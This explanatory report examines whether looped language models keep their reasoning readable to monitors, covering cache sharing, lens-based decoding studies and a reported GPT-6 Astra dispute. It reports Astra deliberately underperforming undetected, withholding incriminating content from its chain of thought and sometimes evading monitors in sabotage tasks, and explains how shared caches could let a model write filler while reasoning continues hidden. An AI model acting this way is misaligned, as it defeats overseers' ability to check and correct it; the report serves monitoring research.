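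A company can apply Redwood's rule before training a model, using only the design. But the rule ignores much of what training does. For example, reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning incomprehensible, and every token would still count as readable. The rule can also be too strict. Redwood regards the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in the definition, because it comes from operations that are long and serial but do very little computation.

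For a predictor, the sampled explanations in the Scientist AI design break up the hidden path as written tokens do. In the bridge example, at most 40 layers separated one readable statement from the next.

### GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, the large looped models were mostly research projects. Then The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looping architecture. According to Kahn, the loops make up only part of the model.

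Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the report as alarmist. They said publicly that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post about the dispute, also cites Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, so outsiders can't convert that ratio into a number of steps.

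OpenAI's documents confirm the loss of monitorability but not the reason for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, doesn't mention loops. It reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected by the monitors, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. Astra also still writes a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models can produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

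Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that he later warned that monitoring is becoming less effective, partly because advanced models can manipulate their chain of thought. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Redwood estimates that even doubling depth through loops would equal years of ordinary growth in depth, so "within a factor of two" doesn't settle the matter.

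Other critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asked for an industry standard. According to the forum post, a company could train a looped model with few loops and easily run it with more later. In most experiments, though, the extra loops added little.

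### When loops share a cache

A limit on loops per token doesn't necessarily limit the hidden depth of a whole answer, which also depends on what each token's computation can use from the tokens before it.

When a transformer generates text, the software stores the vectors that attention needs from each position in a cache, so the network doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A looped model produces a new set of vectors in every loop. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) explains that Ouro keeps these sets separate, so attention in loop 2 reads only what loop 2 produced at other positions. A result from a late loop can therefore reach an early loop only through a written token, as in an ordinary transformer.

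Separate caches take up a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also describe a way for Huginn's loops to share them. Suppose a model runs ten loops but has room for only five sets of vectors. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads the vectors that loop 6 stored at the previous position. The model can build on them for another five loops, and can do the same at the token after that.

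Each new token can therefore add five loops to the hidden path. After 500 tokens, the path could be about 2,500 loops long, compared with ten if the caches were separate. In principle, the model could write meaningless filler while its reasoning continued through the cache. Geiping and colleagues recognise that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops, but nobody has shown a model using this extra depth for a long hidden argument. It is unclear from Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 whether the figure is for one token or a whole answer.

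A predictor that writes nothing largely avoids this problem. If the software processes all the question's tokens together, loop 1 finishes at every position before loop 6 has produced any output for it to read. The long path can form only if the tokens go through the network one at a time. A designer should therefore keep the caches separate or process the question's tokens together, and delete the cache after each query.

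### Reading the state after each loop

Researchers often inspect an ordinary network by applying its output layer to an intermediate state and seeing which words score highest. This method, the logit lens, is only approximate, because the network wasn't trained to feed intermediate states to the output layer. Looped networks are easier to inspect. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) points out that every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final loop, so a tester can use the model's normal route to an output. That route is just the output layer in Ouro, but in Huginn the state must first go through the exit layers, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes.

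Olszowiec and colleagues read the output of eight looped models after every loop. In six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were final after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops for 90% to become final.

Loops that ran after the leading token was fixed still changed the predictor's output, which is a probability. In the six models whose leading token was fixed early, 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came after that point, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing.

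The extra confidence was not always justified. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each loop's predictions of the next token in the prompt, where they knew the right answer. In the two Ouro models trained to reason at length, the gap rose from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the last. Huginn's predictions, by contrast, improved steadily. Anyone building a looped predictor should measure this gap after each loop, because a single measurement at the end would not show how it changed.

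Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for ideas that a model uses but doesn't write. Their tool estimates how a small change in an earlier state affects a later one, averaged over many texts, and uses this to translate the earlier state into words. They gave the larger Ouro model the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". During the first loop, the readable words were "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". By the second loop, "Italy" had appeared, though it wasn't in the prompt, and it remained until the end.

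Another similar question was which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Inside the network, "euro" was strongest in the second loop, then weakened as "Italy" strengthened. Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its state. The readings therefore suggest why one model succeeded and the other failed, which is the kind of explanation people hope to get from written reasoning.

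Wang and Reid also tested whether Huginn's state keeps an early conclusion. They ran the model on one question, then switched the re-injected question to a slightly different one partway through. The final answer changed to match the new question in all 30 cases, even when the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. Huginn thus seems to recompute its answer from the question continually, as a working position should. However, the test used only three pairs of short questions, and the questions in each pair differed by one word.

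### Steps that nobody could read

Other studies had less success. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested whether Huginn solves arithmetic problems step by step when it must answer directly. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result 6 should then have become prominent before the final answer, 7. On 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the final answer rose together in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result moved ahead in most cases. The paper leaves open whether Huginn was then checking its answer.

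The readings also depended on the decoding method. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens produced words like "friendships" and "impulse", while sending the same state through the exit layers produced numbers. A monitor that used only the logit lens at that point would have output nonsense during an ordinary calculation.

There may have been little reasoning in the loops to find. Huginn solved under 5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems without written steps, however many loops it ran, compared with 25% under strict marking or 38% under lenient marking when it wrote out its steps.

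That explanation doesn't work for the looped network in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026). The network learned 2,000 invented facts, then answered questions that required linking up to ten of them. It answered almost all of them correctly, and questions with more links took more loops. Yet none of the intermediate facts ever became readable through the output layer. The network had only 30 million parameters and learned no human language, but it shows that correct multi-step reasoning can remain unreadable with a standard tool.

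*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, on arithmetic problems. One problem asked for the total time someone spent on three 10-minute puzzles and eight 5-minute ones. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the model's successive thoughts, as they would in a written solution. Across four models, the researchers found a complete expected solution in 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. They found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so the matches weren't just chance.

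They also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed which calculation each thought represented, changed a number in the question and checked whether the thought changed to match. When all three such checks had to succeed, they could confirm every step in 67% of the most readable model's correct answers.

Both methods used written solutions in training, which may be why their thoughts resembled written steps. A network that develops its own way of reasoning during training might be much harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that finding a solution in the thoughts doesn't prove that the model used it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer without any of the thoughts.

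### Are loops harder to read than ordinary layers?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that looping by itself doesn't add a new kind of hidden computation. Ordinary layers also compute between one output token and the next, and a larger model can likewise compute more before it produces a token. On this view, people should compare models by their hidden depth, whether or not the layers repeat.

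There is some evidence that looped models are easier to read than ordinary models of equal depth. Wang and Reid compared Huginn, which crosses 68 layers when it runs 16 loops, with an ordinary 64-layer Qwen model. Throughout the loops, reading Huginn's state directly gave its eventual output token 15–25% of the time. For Qwen, the figure never exceeded 9% between layers 8 and 40. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its exit layers had to handle states from many depths, which probably made the states more readable. The translation that Wang and Reid fitted for one Huginn loop was also almost identical to the one for another, so a tester could fit it once and reuse it.

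But tools designed for ordinary networks can fail on looped ones. In Qwen, a single translation carried "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, no translation carried it from one loop into the next, because each loop turns its results into something close to output words and the next loop encodes them again. When Wang and Reid used the standard version of their tool, Ouro's first three loops seemed to contain only punctuation, and a less careful tester might have concluded that "Italy" was absent. They found it only after fitting a separate translation for each loop.

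At equal depth, loops don't seem to be worse, and they may be better if training makes every loop's output meaningful. The greater danger is that they make depth easy to add, since a designer can double the hidden computation without adding parameters.

Better translation tools could make up for some of this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary text. The same approach might work on looped networks.

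When a model reasons in writing, its later steps take the written words, such as "the beam is sound", as input. A translation is only a copy for the observer, and the network continues from the original vectors, including whatever the translation left out. Redwood therefore doesn't count text as a readable point if training has optimised it to describe a model's internal state, however fluent it is.

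The same applies to a predictor that reports its probability after every loop. A record of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.62 shows when the estimate moved, but not why. A designer who wants reasons that the computation depends on has to make the computation pass through statements. Zhou and Lu suggest treating the number of loops between written tokens as an explicit budget. In the illustration with the 27B model, replacing one run of 32 loops with four runs of eight, separated by readable statements, would cut the hidden depth from about 192,000 to about 52,000. The predictor would still have to evaluate those statements and average over them.
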